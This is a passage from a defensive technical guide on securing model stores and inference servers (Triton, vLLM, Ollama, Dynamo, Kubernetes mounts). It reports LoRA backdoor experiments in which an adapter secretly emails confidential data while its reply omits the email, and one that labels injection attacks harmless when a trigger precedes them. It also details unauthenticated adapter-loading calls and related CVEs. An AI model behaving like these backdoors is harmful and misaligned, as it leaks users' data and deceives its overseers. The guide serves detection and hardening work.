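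In September 2026, Red Hat, which sells software for running such servers, reproduced the experiment in *LoRA backdoor threat*. The base model had about 0.5 billion parameters, and the adapter had 8.8 million trainable parameters in a 35 MB file. Red Hat trained the adapter on 270 examples, while Kaplan says the original experiment used about 200.

Red Hat displayed the results for four prompts:

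| Prompt | Base model alone | Base model with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague about a meeting | No leak | No leak |
| Answer a public question | No leak | No leak |
| Help write a section from confidential data | No leak | Emailed the data outside |
| Summarise confidential data | No leak | Emailed the data outside |

The email tool was a local stub that saved each message to a file instead of sending it, and all the drug data was invented. In the case Red Hat printed in full, the user saw a relevant summary that didn't mention the email. The model had also produced text about sending the data secretly, which the chat program hid. The trigger was a subject rather than a fixed phrase, so searching prompts for a particular phrase would not have found it.

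Four prompts are too few to estimate how reliably the backdoor works. Even if the adapter leaked data on 78% of harmless prompts, two chosen at random would both produce no leak about 5% of the time. Two leaks from two trigger prompts are also compatible with a success rate far below 100%. Kaplan calls the model deliberately weak and warns that results may vary.

Red Hat used Kaplan's code and at least one of the same trigger prompts, so its result confirms that the demonstration works on another machine but adds little evidence about larger models or different triggers. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the threat. Origin is developing a product that monitors AI agents, and Red Hat recommends its own security products as the remedy.

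Neither experiment involved one service altering another's files. Red Hat loaded the adapter through a network call, but a server that read the same file from `/models` at start-up would run the same adapter. Kaplan notes that someone who can write to a machine could swap its weights or add an adapter: "No exploit required, just file access."

The consequences depend on what the server lets the model do. If the contract-review server has no tool for sending data, a model with this kind of backdoor can't email the agreements to anyone, but it could still give a lawyer bad advice about one supplier's contracts.

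### Why an accuracy test can miss the change

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) provides a better measurement. Lelle trained adapters to classify prompts as harmless or as injection attacks, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. A backdoor made the adapter label an attack harmless whenever a certain reference to an internet standard came before it.

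An adapter without the backdoor and one with it both answered 111 of 116 ordinary test prompts correctly (95.7%). When the trigger was added to the 60 attacks in the test set, the adapter without the backdoor missed one and the backdoored adapter missed all 60. The usual accuracy scores alone would have given no reason to prefer either adapter.

Accuracy tests can miss a backdoor that responds to rare inputs, because they use typical ones. If a trigger occurs naturally in one prompt in a thousand, a random set of 116 prompts has an 11% chance of containing it. Even if it does, one wrong answer would lower the score by less than one percentage point. If the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker uses, a normal test set will almost certainly not contain it.

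Better performance doesn't show that an adapter is safe either. *LoRA Once, Backdoor Everywhere*, the paper on *LoRATK*, reports that a backdoor adapter can be combined with useful ones without further training, and the result keeps both the backdoor and the useful abilities. The company's lawyers might welcome such an adapter because it handled contracts better than the old one.

### What behavioural tests can detect

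Ordinary tests are still good at finding crude damage, such as a mixture of old and new shards or the wrong tokenizer, because it often produces answers that differ visibly from the approved model's. After each restart, the company can ask the model a fixed set of questions with random sampling turned off and compare its answers with the approved model's. Small differences may come from new hardware or software, so a person has to judge whether they matter.

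Finding a backdoor requires inputs chosen to trigger it. Red Hat recommends prompts with confidential-looking content, prompts that should cause no tool calls, and canaries, which are harmless decoy inputs that reveal a leak. The tester must record every tool call as well as the reply, because in Red Hat's example a tester who read only the reply would have missed the email.

Lelle tested a more systematic method, which adds many candidate phrases to a set of prompts and looks for those that change the classifications. Across 34 adapters, it perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones when the candidates included text similar to the trigger. Without such text, it detected 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters at a setting with no false alarms.

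Choosing those phrases is hard. A backdoor trained on one reference to an RFC, a document in the series that defines internet standards, also responded to other RFC references 96% of the time, but to similar references from other standards bodies only 17% of the time. On a different base model, the backdoor responded to almost any prefix beginning with "per", the first word of the original trigger. With a trigger made of common words, one of the method's two measures failed completely.

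Lelle found a statistic, computed from an adapter's weights without running the model, that perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Red Hat's claim that scanning the weights can't reveal a backdoor at all is therefore too strong. On a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the same statistic ranked a backdoored adapter above a clean one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. His behavioural method worked on the larger model without adjustment. His experiments used fixed trigger phrases and a simple classification task, so they don't show whether either method can find a backdoor triggered by a subject such as confidential drug data.

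Kaplan proposes monitoring the model's actions in service, which could catch an email to an unknown address even if every earlier test missed the trigger. Monitoring would be less useful against subtly slanted advice, which involves no unusual action.

The company has an easier task when someone alters a model it has already approved. It can compare each file's digest, a short fingerprint of the exact contents, with the approved digest and restore the approved copy if they differ, without first finding the trigger. Behavioural tests matter most before approval, when the publisher has to decide whether to add a new model to the store.

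| File type | Possible effect of a change | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Runs code when loaded, or changes answers | Use safetensors only; if pickle is unavoidable, force restricted loading and keep PyTorch updated |
| Safetensors weights | Changes answers, generally or only for certain inputs | Let only the publisher write; compare with the approved copy |
| Adapter | Adds a hidden behaviour while ordinary accuracy stays the same | Let only the publisher write; test with likely triggers and record tool calls before approval |
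| Python code supplied with a model, including Triton's `model.py` | Runs with the serving process's rights | Disable it where no model needs it; otherwise review the code and limit the process's access |
| Configuration | Selects a backend, points to code or changes limits on input | Let only the publisher write; review changes as if they were code |
| Chat template | Adds hidden instructions to conversations | Compare each line with the approved version; run templates in a sandbox |
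| Tokenizer | Changes the words the model receives or the user reads | Publish it together with its weights; compare answers to fixed questions |

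## Inference servers that accept model changes over the network

If the company makes `/models` read-only for every service except the publishing job, the least-trusted-writer rule raises the contract-review server's bound to 3, but only if changing files is the only way to change the model. Many inference servers also have a management interface, and anyone who can call it can change the model without write access to the directory. Those callers belong in *W(a)*, the set of identities that can change an artefact. If the notebook server can call the contract-review server's management interface, the bound drops back to 0.

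By default, a pod in a Kubernetes cluster can probably reach the management calls of an inference server in the same cluster, because pods accept connections from one another unless an administrator restricts them. Servers often accept management calls on the same port as inference requests, so an engineer who opens that port to let a program use the model may also be letting the program change it.

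### Triton: uploading a model with the load call

Triton accepts load calls only in explicit mode. The caller names a model and can attach a configuration and the model's files to the request. These files arrive over the network, so a read-only repository does not block them. An investigator who checks `/models` may wrongly conclude that the server is running the approved files, because they are still there while the server runs different ones.

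In September 2023, a member of huntr, a community that looks for flaws in AI software, reported that Triton did not properly check the names of attached files. An attacker could use a name that led out of the model's directory to overwrite other files on the server. This path traversal flaw is now listed as CVE-2023-31036. Protect AI, a machine-learning security company, could not reproduce it with the original demonstration but succeeded after minor changes. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in Triton 2.40, shipped in container 23.11.

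An attacker who overwrote a file had to wait for their code to run. If they altered a login script, for example, it ran only when somebody logged in. While looking for a quicker method, Protect AI found that the path traversal was unnecessary. A load call could include both a configuration that selected the Python backend and the Python code for that backend to run. This worked on 23.12, then the latest release, because it used the load call as NVIDIA had designed it.

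Triton's maintainers responded by writing the hardening guide. In the current version, NVIDIA warns that enabling load calls or polling can lead to arbitrary code execution. NVIDIA's user guide still lists the extension containing the load call, so an operator who turns on explicit mode should assume that remote upload still works.

For operators who need explicit mode, Protect AI suggests removing the Python backend and blocking formats such as pickle. Those steps address code execution, but a caller could still upload a model in a safe format that gives different answers, so the operator also has to control who can upload models.

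Triton can require a shared secret for chosen categories of call, such as model management. It has separate settings for HTTP and gRPC, two protocols programs use to call one another, and both are on by default. An operator who protects the load call over HTTP but forgets gRPC leaves that call open over gRPC. Encryption for gRPC is off by default, so without a gateway or other protection, someone who can watch the network traffic could read the secret. The operator also passes the secret to Triton in its launch command, where anyone allowed to read the pod's specification may find it.

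### vLLM: one key for inference and adapter changes

vLLM can add an adapter to a running model through a call named `/v1/load_lora_adapter`. The caller supplies a name for the adapter and a path to its files. Two settings have to be on before the call works, and neither is on by default: the launch option `--enable-lora` and the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* advises against using this feature in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

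Operators can also configure an API key, a secret string that callers must send with their requests. According to vLLM's *Security* guide for version 0.26.0, the same key check applies to the load call and to inference. The key therefore blocks callers who don't have it but does not separate inference access from write access. If the company gives the key to the lawyers' contract application, anyone who takes over that application can load an adapter as well as ask questions.

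The server requires no key for `/update_weights`, the call that replaces the model's weights. The call exists for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly sends new weights to the server. The training program must first set up a transfer engine, but that call needs no key either. On a server that generates text, anyone who can reach the HTTP port can send both calls, even if the operator has configured a key and turned adapter loading off.

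PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now lists vLLM 0.29.0. In the newest edition of vLLM's *Security* guide, the inference key still protects the adapter call but not `/update_weights`. The guide also describes a change to vLLM's optional gRPC port, which has no authentication. In version 0.26.0, clients could use that port only to generate text. It now also has a control service that can pause the model, shut down some servers and start weight updates if the operator has configured them. One option, `--grpc-port`, turns on both services, so an operator who opened the port for inference could expose an open management interface by upgrading vLLM without changing any settings.

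vLLM's key check has had a serious flaw that let callers skip it. vLLM decided whether a request needed a key from an address rebuilt partly from text the caller supplied, but it chose which function to run from the real address, and a caller could make the two differ. CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists versions from 0.3.0 as affected and 0.22.0 as the fixed version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* scores the flaw at 9.1 out of 10. On an affected server with both adapter settings on, anyone who could reach the port could presumably have loaded an adapter without a key. Servers behind a standards-compliant web server such as nginx were not affected.

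### What a caller needs to load an adapter into vLLM

Red Hat used this load call to reproduce an adapter backdoor. It writes that when runtime updating is on, "any client that can POST to the vLLM API" can inject an arbitrary adapter. It adds that the attacker does not need to modify any files on disk and leaves no audit log entry beyond a standard success code.

The first part is true of a server with no API key, which is vLLM's default. If the operator sets a key, the caller needs it, at least on versions without the bypass. Red Hat's checklist recommends setting a key or putting a gateway in front of the server.

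The adapter also has to come from somewhere, because the call carries a path and no weights. In Red Hat's demonstration, the file was already on the machine that ran vLLM. vLLM's source code shows how the server interprets the path:

1. If it is an absolute path, or starts with the symbol for the user's home directory, vLLM looks there on the server's own file system.
2. If it is a relative path that exists on the server, vLLM uses that.
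3. Otherwise, vLLM treats it as the name of a repository on Hugging Face's public site and tries to download it. A setting can switch this to ModelScope, a similar site.

An attacker who cannot write to any directory that the server reads could therefore publish an adapter online and give the server its name. Red Hat's word "arbitrary" is justified if the server can reach the internet. Otherwise, the attacker can only load adapters the server can already access. These might include a withdrawn version in `/models`, or a file the attacker has placed on another shared volume, such as a scratch directory that the notebook server also mounts.

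vLLM's current code logs the name and path of every adapter that it loads this way, and the name of every one that it removes, which contradicts the claim about logs. These entries don't identify the caller, and they are useful only if the company copies them somewhere the attacker can't reach.

In Red Hat's sequence of three requests, the attacker loads an adapter under a new name, sends it a prompt and then unloads it. This attack is also limited because an adapter affects only requests that specify its name, so other people's data passes through it only if their applications specify that name too.

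To reach the lawyers, the attacker would replace the adapter they already use. vLLM normally rejects a name that is already in use, but it allows the replacement if the caller sets the `load_inplace` option. The attacker could find the adapter's name through the call that lists available models, which also shows the path each adapter came from. Before it tries to load the files, vLLM otherwise checks only that the request has a name and a path. It does not compare the adapter with an approved copy. From the next request on, the lawyers would get answers from the new adapter, without a restart or any change to `/models`.

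A vLLM server can also load an adapter without a management call. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes add-ons that look for an adapter when a user first requests it. If a user sends a question to a model named `leases` and the server has no such adapter in memory, the add-on looks for a subdirectory of that name in a directory the operator has chosen. If it finds a suitable adapter, vLLM loads it, answers the question and keeps the adapter available. The operator must first turn on runtime updating and set the directory. Anyone with write access to that directory can then publish an adapter, and anyone with inference access can make the server load it.

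### Ollama: every call on one open interface

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine, uses the same interface for querying models and for creating, downloading, uploading and deleting them. The interface has no built-in authentication. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, but a server that other services use has to accept them over the network.

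OSV's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025) lists Ollama's missing authentication on model management as a vulnerability, with a score of 9.8 out of 10. It gives 0.12.3 as the last affected version but doesn't name a fixed version. Later versions may also lack authentication, since Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon*, which covers activity in spring 2026, still describes Ollama as having none built in. It also reports a separate, unpatched flaw in the download call that affects versions up to 0.18.1.

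If two Ollama servers share a model directory, a delete call to one can remove files that the other needs the next time it loads the model. A create call can build a new version of a model with a different system prompt and give it the old name. Both calls have to write to the store, so a read-only mount should make them fail. The operator should test that Ollama still starts and answers questions with this mount.

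In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reported 12,269 Ollama servers that answered on the public internet without authentication. LeakIX, which runs a search service for exposed systems, counted them in its own continuous scans. About a third were on the networks of the hosting companies AWS, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo. Roughly 1,000 ran versions with CVE-2024-37032, an older flaw that let a malicious model source make Ollama write files outside its model directory. Triton's load call had the same kind of flaw.

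The scan counts servers that answered, but it doesn't distinguish companies' production systems from abandoned experiments or honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It also doesn't show how many of the servers anyone had tampered with.

LeakIX also uses the count in an argument with Ollama's maintainers, who have rejected several proposals to add authentication. The maintainers say users' needs vary and a proxy in front of Ollama can handle access. LeakIX agrees that a proxy works but says nobody sets one up. The count doesn't prove this, because it excludes servers behind working proxies, and LeakIX gives no total number of installations. It does show that thousands of people have put Ollama on the internet without a proxy, which is a good argument for safer defaults.

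Zenity Labs' honeypots recorded a few dozen suspicious requests from three network addresses between 24 March and 11 April 2026. The senders asked Ollama to download a "model" from a web address they controlled, then presumably watched to see whether the server contacted it. A server that did so would be one that downloads models from a source the caller chooses. Some senders tried the upload call in the same way. Zenity considers this reconnaissance and reports no successful exploitation. A few dozen requests to one company's decoys are too little evidence to judge how common such attacks are.

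| Server and call | Available by default? | Built-in authentication | Where the new model comes from | Does a read-only model store prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton, load | No, needs explicit mode | None unless the operator sets a shared secret | The request or the repository | No |
| vLLM, load adapter | No, needs two settings | The inference key, if the operator sets one | A path on the server or a public repository | No |
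| vLLM, update weights | Yes, on servers that generate text | None, even with a key | A training program | No |
| Ollama, create or download | Yes | None | Existing models or a source the caller names | It should, but needs testing |

### Turning changes off and preloading adapters

If a server never needs to change its model while running, it is best to disable the calls that change it. In Triton, this means leaving the control mode at "none", and in vLLM, leaving `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` unset. Red Hat suggests a cluster rule that blocks any server with that variable from starting, because engineers sometimes copy it from a development setup. The example rule rejects every non-empty value, including the "0" that Red Hat's checklist allows, so omitting the variable is simpler than setting it to zero. These measures do not close `/update_weights`, so the operator needs network controls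 for it.

The contract-review server can still use its adapter. The operator names the approved adapters in the launch command with vLLM's `--lora-modules` option, and the server loads them at start-up. The option accepts either a path or the name of a public repository, and vLLM's first example uses a repository. A company should instead give the path to a particular version in `/models`, because whoever controls an online repository can change what the server loads at its next start. Red Hat labels the path in its example "digest-pinned", but a version number in a path doesn't prevent the files there from changing.

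With preloading, every new adapter requires a restart. If six replicas each take five minutes to start and the company replaces them one at a time, a change takes half an hour. That is tolerable for an adapter that changes monthly, but not for one that changes hourly.

### A proxy that permits only named calls

If management calls can't be turned off, as in Ollama, the operator can put a proxy between the server and its users. The proxy checks who sent each request and forwards it only if it is on a list of permitted calls. The list might contain only `/v1/chat/completions` for the contract-review server, or `/api/chat` and `/api/generate` for an Ollama server.

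vLLM recommends this kind of list over relying on the API key. Listing what to permit is safer than listing what to block, because a new release can add calls that the operator has never heard of. In vLLM, add-ons can introduce calls of their own too, and the key covers them only if their addresses begin with certain prefixes. An add-on can even take over the address of an existing call, which a proxy that looks only at addresses would not notice, so the operator has to review add-ons as part of the server's code.

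The proxy helps only if requests can't go around it. The server should accept connections only from the proxy. This can be done by running both in the same pod and having the server listen only on localhost, or by using a network rule to block all other connections. Such rules must cover every port. Even a carefully configured HTTP proxy doesn't protect vLLM's gRPC port if the notebook server can connect to that port directly.

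A list of permitted calls also can't stop changes that a permitted call triggers. With one of vLLM's resolver add-ons enabled, an ordinary chat request can load a new adapter by giving the adapter's name as the model. An operator who uses the add-on would need a proxy that checks this name against the approved adapters, while checking the address being called is enough without the add-on.

### Separate credentials and a separate port

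Administrators who need the management calls should use credentials that no inference client holds. Triton's restricted categories allow this directly. vLLM applies a single key check to both inference and management calls, so the proxy has to separate them. The proxy can be the only client with vLLM's key, give users and administrators their own accounts, and forward adapter calls only from administrators. Individual accounts also let the logs show which administrator made a change, which isn't possible when several share a secret.

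Putting management on its own port makes the network rules simpler. A basic Kubernetes network policy controls which pods can connect to which port, but not what requests they send. Red Hat's example policy lets only certain pods connect to vLLM's port 8000. The permitted gateway can still send any call to that port, so the gateway has to filter out management calls itself. With a separate management port, the policy could block the gateway from that port completely.

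NVIDIA's Dynamo takes user questions and adapter changes on separate ports. In the examples in NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, questions go to the frontend on port 8000, and adapter changes go to each worker's system port, 9090. Both the adapter feature and the system port's management calls are off by default. NVIDIA tells operators to keep the system port on a trusted administrative network. Its example load call includes no password or key, so in that setup anyone who can reach the port can load an adapter.

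The worker can fetch adapters from local files, storage buckets or Hugging Face, and it keeps downloaded copies in its own cache. As with Triton and vLLM, a read-only `/models` would not prevent model changes. An attacker who reached the port could make the worker load anything its storage credentials allow it to read.

Red Hat's network policy generally would not stop a compromised sidecar (a helper container in the server's pod) or a developer using `kubectl port-forward`, a command that relays connections from the developer's computer into the cluster. Red Hat says it would stop both, but containers in one pod share a network address and can connect to each other without passing through the policy, and forwarded connections usually enter the pod through the machine that hosts it. NVIDIA's own instructions use port forwarding to reach Dynamo's system port. The company should therefore treat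 permission to forward ports to a model server as write access, and give it only to people it would trust to publish a model.

### Servers whose models must change while running

Some services have good reason to change adapters often. A company might keep one adapter for each of several hundred customers but have room in memory for only a few dozen at a time. Loading adapters on demand is much cheaper than running a separate server for each customer.

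Programs called controllers can manage these changes. In Dynamo, an administrator creates a Kubernetes object that names an adapter and its source, and the system then sends the load call to every suitable worker. AIBrix's *LoRA Dynamic Loading* describes a similar controller for vLLM, which needs runtime updating turned on. This means that the risky setting can be necessary in production, and the company has to make up for it by isolating the management calls:

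- Only the controller can reach them, while users go through a proxy that permits inference alone.
- The controller loads adapters only from a location where the publishing job is the sole writer.
- The server can't connect to public model sites, so a mistaken or malicious name can't start a download.
- Only people with the right to publish can create or edit the objects that the controller follows.

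The controller then joins *W(a)* for every server it manages. If a flaw in the controller lets the notebook server choose which adapter to load, the notebook server is effectively back in *W(a)*.

Reinforcement learning requires more isolation. The model generates answers, the training program scores them and computes new weights, and the server has to receive those weights before it generates the next batch. vLLM supports this with its weight-update call and its option to replace an adapter in place. The cycle may repeat thousands of times in one run, so nobody can approve each version.

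The training program must therefore have write access to the model in the server's memory, and the company should use that server for nothing else. According to vLLM's documentation, communication between its machines is insecure by default. The PyTorch component it uses sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks, so the machines need an isolated network. If the company uses Ray to spread the work across these machines, anyone who can submit work to the Ray cluster can run code on all of its machines, so the company should treat everyone with that access as equally trusted.

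The training servers need to read the starting model from `/models` but don't need to write there. When the run ends, the company can save the final weights to a separate location and have the publishing job examine them as it would a model from outside. The chat and contract-review servers then receive the new model as an ordinary release, and neither has to accept weight updates over the network.

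### Testing who can change a model

The company can check these arrangements by sending harmless management calls from each place an attacker might be. It should try from the notebook server, the chat server and a lawyer's computer, first without credentials and then with an ordinary inference key. Each attempt should go both through the proxy and straight to the inference server's address, on every open port.

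The tester can use requests that are designed to fail. If the tester sends vLLM's load call with an empty adapter name, a reply that both a name and a path are required shows that the call got past the access controls, though nothing has loaded. If the controls work, the proxy will refuse the call or the connection will fail. For Ollama, the tester can ask to delete a model that doesn't exist. If Ollama replies that it can't find the model, the call got through. Triton in mode "none" should reject any load call, so a call with a made-up model name is enough to test this.

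Weight updates are riskier to test because a successful call may disrupt the running model, so the tester should try them on a copy of the server with the same network rules. All the tests are worth repeating after each upgrade because a new version can add management calls to a port that had none, as happened with vLLM's gRPC port.

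## Read-only mounts and separate accounts on hosts and clusters

The files themselves still need protection after the management calls are closed. If all four services run on one Linux machine, each under its own account, ordinary file permissions can stop three of them from changing `/models`.

### Owners, groups and mode bits

Every Linux file has an owner, a group and a set of mode bits. The bits grant read, write and execute permission separately to the owner, the members of the group and everyone else. A directory listing shows them as letters, such as `rw-r-----`, which means the owner can read and write, the group can only read, and others can do neither. Commands usually take one digit each for the owner, the group and everyone else, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute, so the same permissions are written as 640.

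A file's owner can change its mode bits. If the chat server's account owns the weights, marking them read-only prevents accidental changes but not attacks, because anyone who controls the server can make the file writable again.

Write permission on a directory, together with execute permission, lets an account create, rename and delete the entries in that directory, including files that belong to someone else. *unlink(2)*, the Linux manual page for the call that deletes files, lists write access to the file's directory as a requirement, but not write access to the file itself. Cloudera's *ACLs with Sticky Bit* describes the same rule for renaming.

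Suppose the publisher owns `weights.safetensors` and has removed everyone's write permission, but the chat server can write to the directory that contains it. An attacker on the chat server can't edit the file, but they can save their own weights beside it and rename them to `weights.safetensors`, replacing the original. Directories further up need the same protection. If the file is in `/models/base/7` and the attacker can write to `/models/base`, they can rename `7` to `7-old` and create a new `7`, even if only the publisher can write inside the original.

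The sticky bit is a mode bit for directories that lets only a file's owner, the directory's owner and privileged processes delete or rename the file. It suits places like `/tmp`, where many accounts need to create files. It doesn't stop anyone from adding a file, so it is a poor fit for a model store.

### Accounts for the publisher and the servers

A safer arrangement makes the publishing job's account, here `modelpub`, the owner of everything in the store. Each server runs under a separate account that can read the files through a group:

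| Path | Owner | Group | Directory mode | File mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/models` and `/models/base` | `modelpub` | `modelread` | 750 | 640 |
| `/models/adapters` | `modelpub` | `modelread` | 750 | 640 |
| `/models/adapters/contracts` | `modelpub` | `contractread` | 750 | 640 |

All three servers belong to `modelread`. Only the contract-review and notebook servers belong to `contractread`, since the chat server loads no adapter.

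The publishing job should set these modes explicitly. Some copying commands preserve the permissions of the source, so a download that arrived with group write access would keep it in the store. The following command lists anything that another account owns, or that the group or others can write to:

`find /models ! -type l \( ! -user modelpub -o -perm /022 \)`

The command should print nothing. The `! -type l` part skips symbolic links, which on Linux always appear to be writable by everyone. Some file systems also support access control lists, which can give other accounts write access, so the company should check those separately. It should also check who can edit the publishing job's scripts. If the notebook server's account can edit a script that runs as `modelpub`, it can use that script to change any model.

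Containers can undermine this arrangement because Linux identifies accounts by number, and many containers built from one image use the same number. Unless an administrator sets up remapping, a number inside a Docker container refers to the same account on the host. According to Intel's caching guide, its inference containers all run as user 1001 in group 0 by default. The file system would therefore treat two services that use the image as one account, and if either downloaded the weights, both would own them.

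Intel suggests preparing a cache directory with `chmod 1777`, which lets everyone write to it and sets the sticky bit. The sticky bit doesn't protect two containers from each other if both run as user 1001. When Intel's container starts, it looks for a local directory named after the model's organisation and name, and uses it if it exists. If nobody has created that organisation's directory yet, another account could create it and put its own model there, even if that account has a different user number. Intel offers group write access as an alternative to 1777, but every container belongs to group 0 by default, so this also lets them all write.

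The operator can give each container its own user number with Docker's `--user` option. Intel's open-source OpenVINO Model Server runs as user 5000 by default, and OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* notes that the operator may need to change this to load mounted models with restricted access.

### What a read-only container mount adds

A bind mount makes a directory on the host appear inside a container. Docker's *Bind mounts* confirms that containers can write to such directories by default. Adding the `readonly` option changes this:

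`docker run --mount type=bind,src=/models,dst=/models,readonly ...`

Linux then refuses every write through that mount, whoever owns the files and even if their mode bits are wrong. File permissions do not stop root, but a read-only mount does. An attacker who used the Pwn2Own flaw to become root in a Triton container still could not write through the mount, as long as the container had only Docker's default privileges.

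A read-only mount blocks only writes made through that mount. Docker's example mounts one directory twice in the same container, as writable `/app` and read-only `/app2`. A new directory created in `/app` immediately appears in `/app2`. Likewise, the publisher, or anyone else with write access by another route, can change a file that a server reads through a read-only mount.

Several common configurations open such a route:

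- A container that runs with Docker's `--privileged` option can usually make the mount writable again, or mount the host's disk somewhere else. Root needs the right to change mounts for this, which Docker normally withholds.
- A second mount may cover the same files. An operator who protects `/models` but also mounts the host's `/` at `/host` for a monitoring tool has left the store writable at `/host/models`.
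- Some tools need access to Docker's control socket. Anyone who can use it can start a new container with a writable mount of any directory on the host.
- An administrator of the host can change the files directly.

Mounting `/models` read-only may not protect other file systems mounted inside it. Suppose the company keeps adapters on a second disk, mounted at `/models/adapters`. With Linux 5.12 or later, Docker makes such submounts read-only along with their parent. On older kernels it leaves them writable by default, so the adapters would be unprotected even though the base model was safe. Setting `bind-recursive=readonly` produces an error on an older kernel, so the operator learns of the problem when starting the container.

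Docker also ignores the short form `:ro` for bind mounts in services, which are groups of containers that can run across several machines. Operators can check a mount with `docker inspect`, which shows `"RW": false` if the mount is read-only.

### Access modes and read-only mounts in Kubernetes

Kubernetes has two settings that seem to do the same job, the access mode and the `readOnly` option. A persistent volume, the object that represents a piece of storage, has an access mode such as ReadOnlyMany or ReadWriteMany. A pod reaches the volume through a claim, which also requests an access mode. The `readOnly` option is set separately on each container's mount.

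Only the mount option protects the files. Kubernetes uses access modes to match claims with volumes, and sometimes to decide where a volume can be mounted. Kubernetes' *Persistent Volumes* states that access modes "do not enforce write protection once the storage has been mounted", and that creating a volume as ReadOnlyMany doesn't guarantee it will be read-only.

In *Read-Only Persistent Volumes on vSAN File Services*, Hogan (2020) requested a ReadOnlyMany volume and attached two pods to it. The access mode did not stop pods from writing. Whether a pod could write depended on the `readOnly` setting in its own definition. Hogan found it strange that the volume claim did not control this. An engineer who set only ReadOnlyMany would have mistakenly believed the files were safe.

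| Setting | What it governs | Does it stop writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Access mode ReadOnlyMany | Which claims match which volumes | No |
| Access mode ReadWriteOncePod | How many pods can use the volume | No, but only one pod can use it |
| `readOnly: true` on a container's mount | That container | Yes, for that container |
| `readOnly: true` on the pod's reference to the claim | Every container in the pod | Yes, for that pod |
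| Read-only export on the file server | Every machine the export rule covers | Yes, for those machines |

The third row leaves a gap because a pod can have several containers. According to the Kubernetes guide to volumes, another container in the same pod may mount the volume read-write. For example, a log collector added to the contract-review server's pod could have a writable mount even if the server's mount was read-only.

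Kubernetes is less strict than current versions of Docker because it leaves the submounts of a read-only mount writable by default. The `recursiveReadOnly` option makes them read-only too. It was experimental in version 1.30, when Kubernetes' *recursive read only mounts* (2024) described it, and became stable in version 1.33, but it is still off unless the operator sets it. If the machine doesn't support the feature, the value `Enabled` prevents the pod from starting, while `IfPossible` falls back to an ordinary read-only mount, which can leave submounts writable.

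Anyone who can create or edit pods can leave out `readOnly`. They may not need the claim either, because a pod's definition can name an NFS server and directory to mount directly. The setting in the last row of the table guards against both. An NFS server can export `/models` as writable to the machine that runs the publishing job and read-only to every other machine. The server then rejects writes from a serving machine even if a pod's mount is writable or an attacker has become root on that machine.

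File ownership alone would not stop a serving machine from changing models on NFS. In the common configuration, the file server accepts whatever user ID the client machine reports, so someone with root on a serving machine could switch to the `modelpub` account and be treated as its owner. The usual protection treats a client's root as an unprivileged user, but it does not prevent root from switching accounts first.

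### Downloading with an init container

An init container is a Kubernetes container that runs to completion before the main container of its pod starts. It can have a different view of the file system, so the download can have a writable mount without giving one to the server:

1. Kubernetes creates the pod and attaches a volume to it.
2. The init container mounts the volume read-write, downloads the model and exits.
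3. The server starts, mounts the same volume read-only and loads the model.

By the time an attacker takes over the server, the process that had write access has already ended. According to Kubernetes' *Init Containers*, init containers can also hold secrets that the main containers can't read. Intel uses this for the token that some models on Hugging Face require. The init container has the token while it downloads the weights, and the serving container never receives it.

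The pattern works only if the serving container's mount is read-only. KServe, a Kubernetes platform for serving models, configures both mounts itself. Code quoted by Dong in *Model Cache Proposal*, a design document for the project, gives a writable mount to the storage initializer, the init container that downloads the model, and a read-only mount to the server. In contrast, the sample in KitOps' *Deploying a ModelKit to Kubernetes with the Kit Init Container* mounts the volume in the application container without `readOnly`, so the application can rewrite the model that the init container delivered.

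Operators also have to combine Intel's instructions from different documents. Its security guide reserves write access for the init container, but the Docker example in its caching guide mounts the server's cache without a read-only option. The manifest in Intel's *Deploy on Kubernetes*, updated in September 2026, has no model cache. Its production checklist includes adding one and mounting it read-only after the download. An operator who copied the examples without following this advice would end up with a writable cache.

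The Kubernetes manifest also sets `fsGroup: 0`, which makes a mounted volume writable by the container's group. Intel tells operators to keep it only while the volume still needs to be written to. On a shared store, it could undo the publisher's mode bits, depending on the type of storage, so the servers should not use this setting.

How much protection an init container gives depends on the volume. KServe defaults to an `emptyDir`, a temporary volume that belongs to one pod, so a faulty download damages only that pod's model. With a shared volume, every pod's init container can write to everyone's models whenever the pod starts. Anyone who can edit the notebook server's pod could then change its init container to alter the files that the contract-review server loads. Two pods that start together may also download into the same directory at once. In notes from June 2024, Dong raises this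 problem for downloads to shared local disks.

A shared store is therefore safer when the download is a single job that runs once, separately from every server. Dong's proposal for caching models in KServe and AMD's *Example* for running the Kimi K3 model on Kubernetes both use such a job.

### Node caches and shared file systems

Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, a managed cluster service for AI, caches model weights on each machine's local disk. AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching* describes an operator (a program that manages other programs in the cluster) that downloads the weights before the servers start, and the serving pods mount them read-only. Each deployment (a group of identical replicas) has its own cache directory, and the operator removes the cached files when an administrator deletes the deployment.

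An attacker who takes over a serving pod in this design can't change the cache through the pod's mount. Only the operator or someone with access to the machine can change it. But the pod uses a `hostPath` volume, which exposes a directory of the host machine, so another pod on the same machine with a writable `hostPath` mount could reach the cached weights. Kyverno's *Ensure Read Only hostPath* provides a cluster rule that rejects such pods. The stricter rule in Nirmata's *Disallow Host Path* forbids all `hostPath` volumes, so a cluster that applies it would need an exception for HyperPod's cache.

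If a HyperPod pod starts on a machine without cached weights, it loads them from remote storage so that the service keeps running. The integrity of what the pod serves therefore depends on who can write to the remote storage as well as to the local disk. AWS suggests running `kubectl describe pod` to see which copy a pod uses. If the output shows no `hostPath` volume, the pod is loading the remote copy.

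A shared file system needs less space and is easier to inspect, but a single change reaches further. Suppose the contract-review server has six replicas, three on each of two machines, and uses a 140 GB model:

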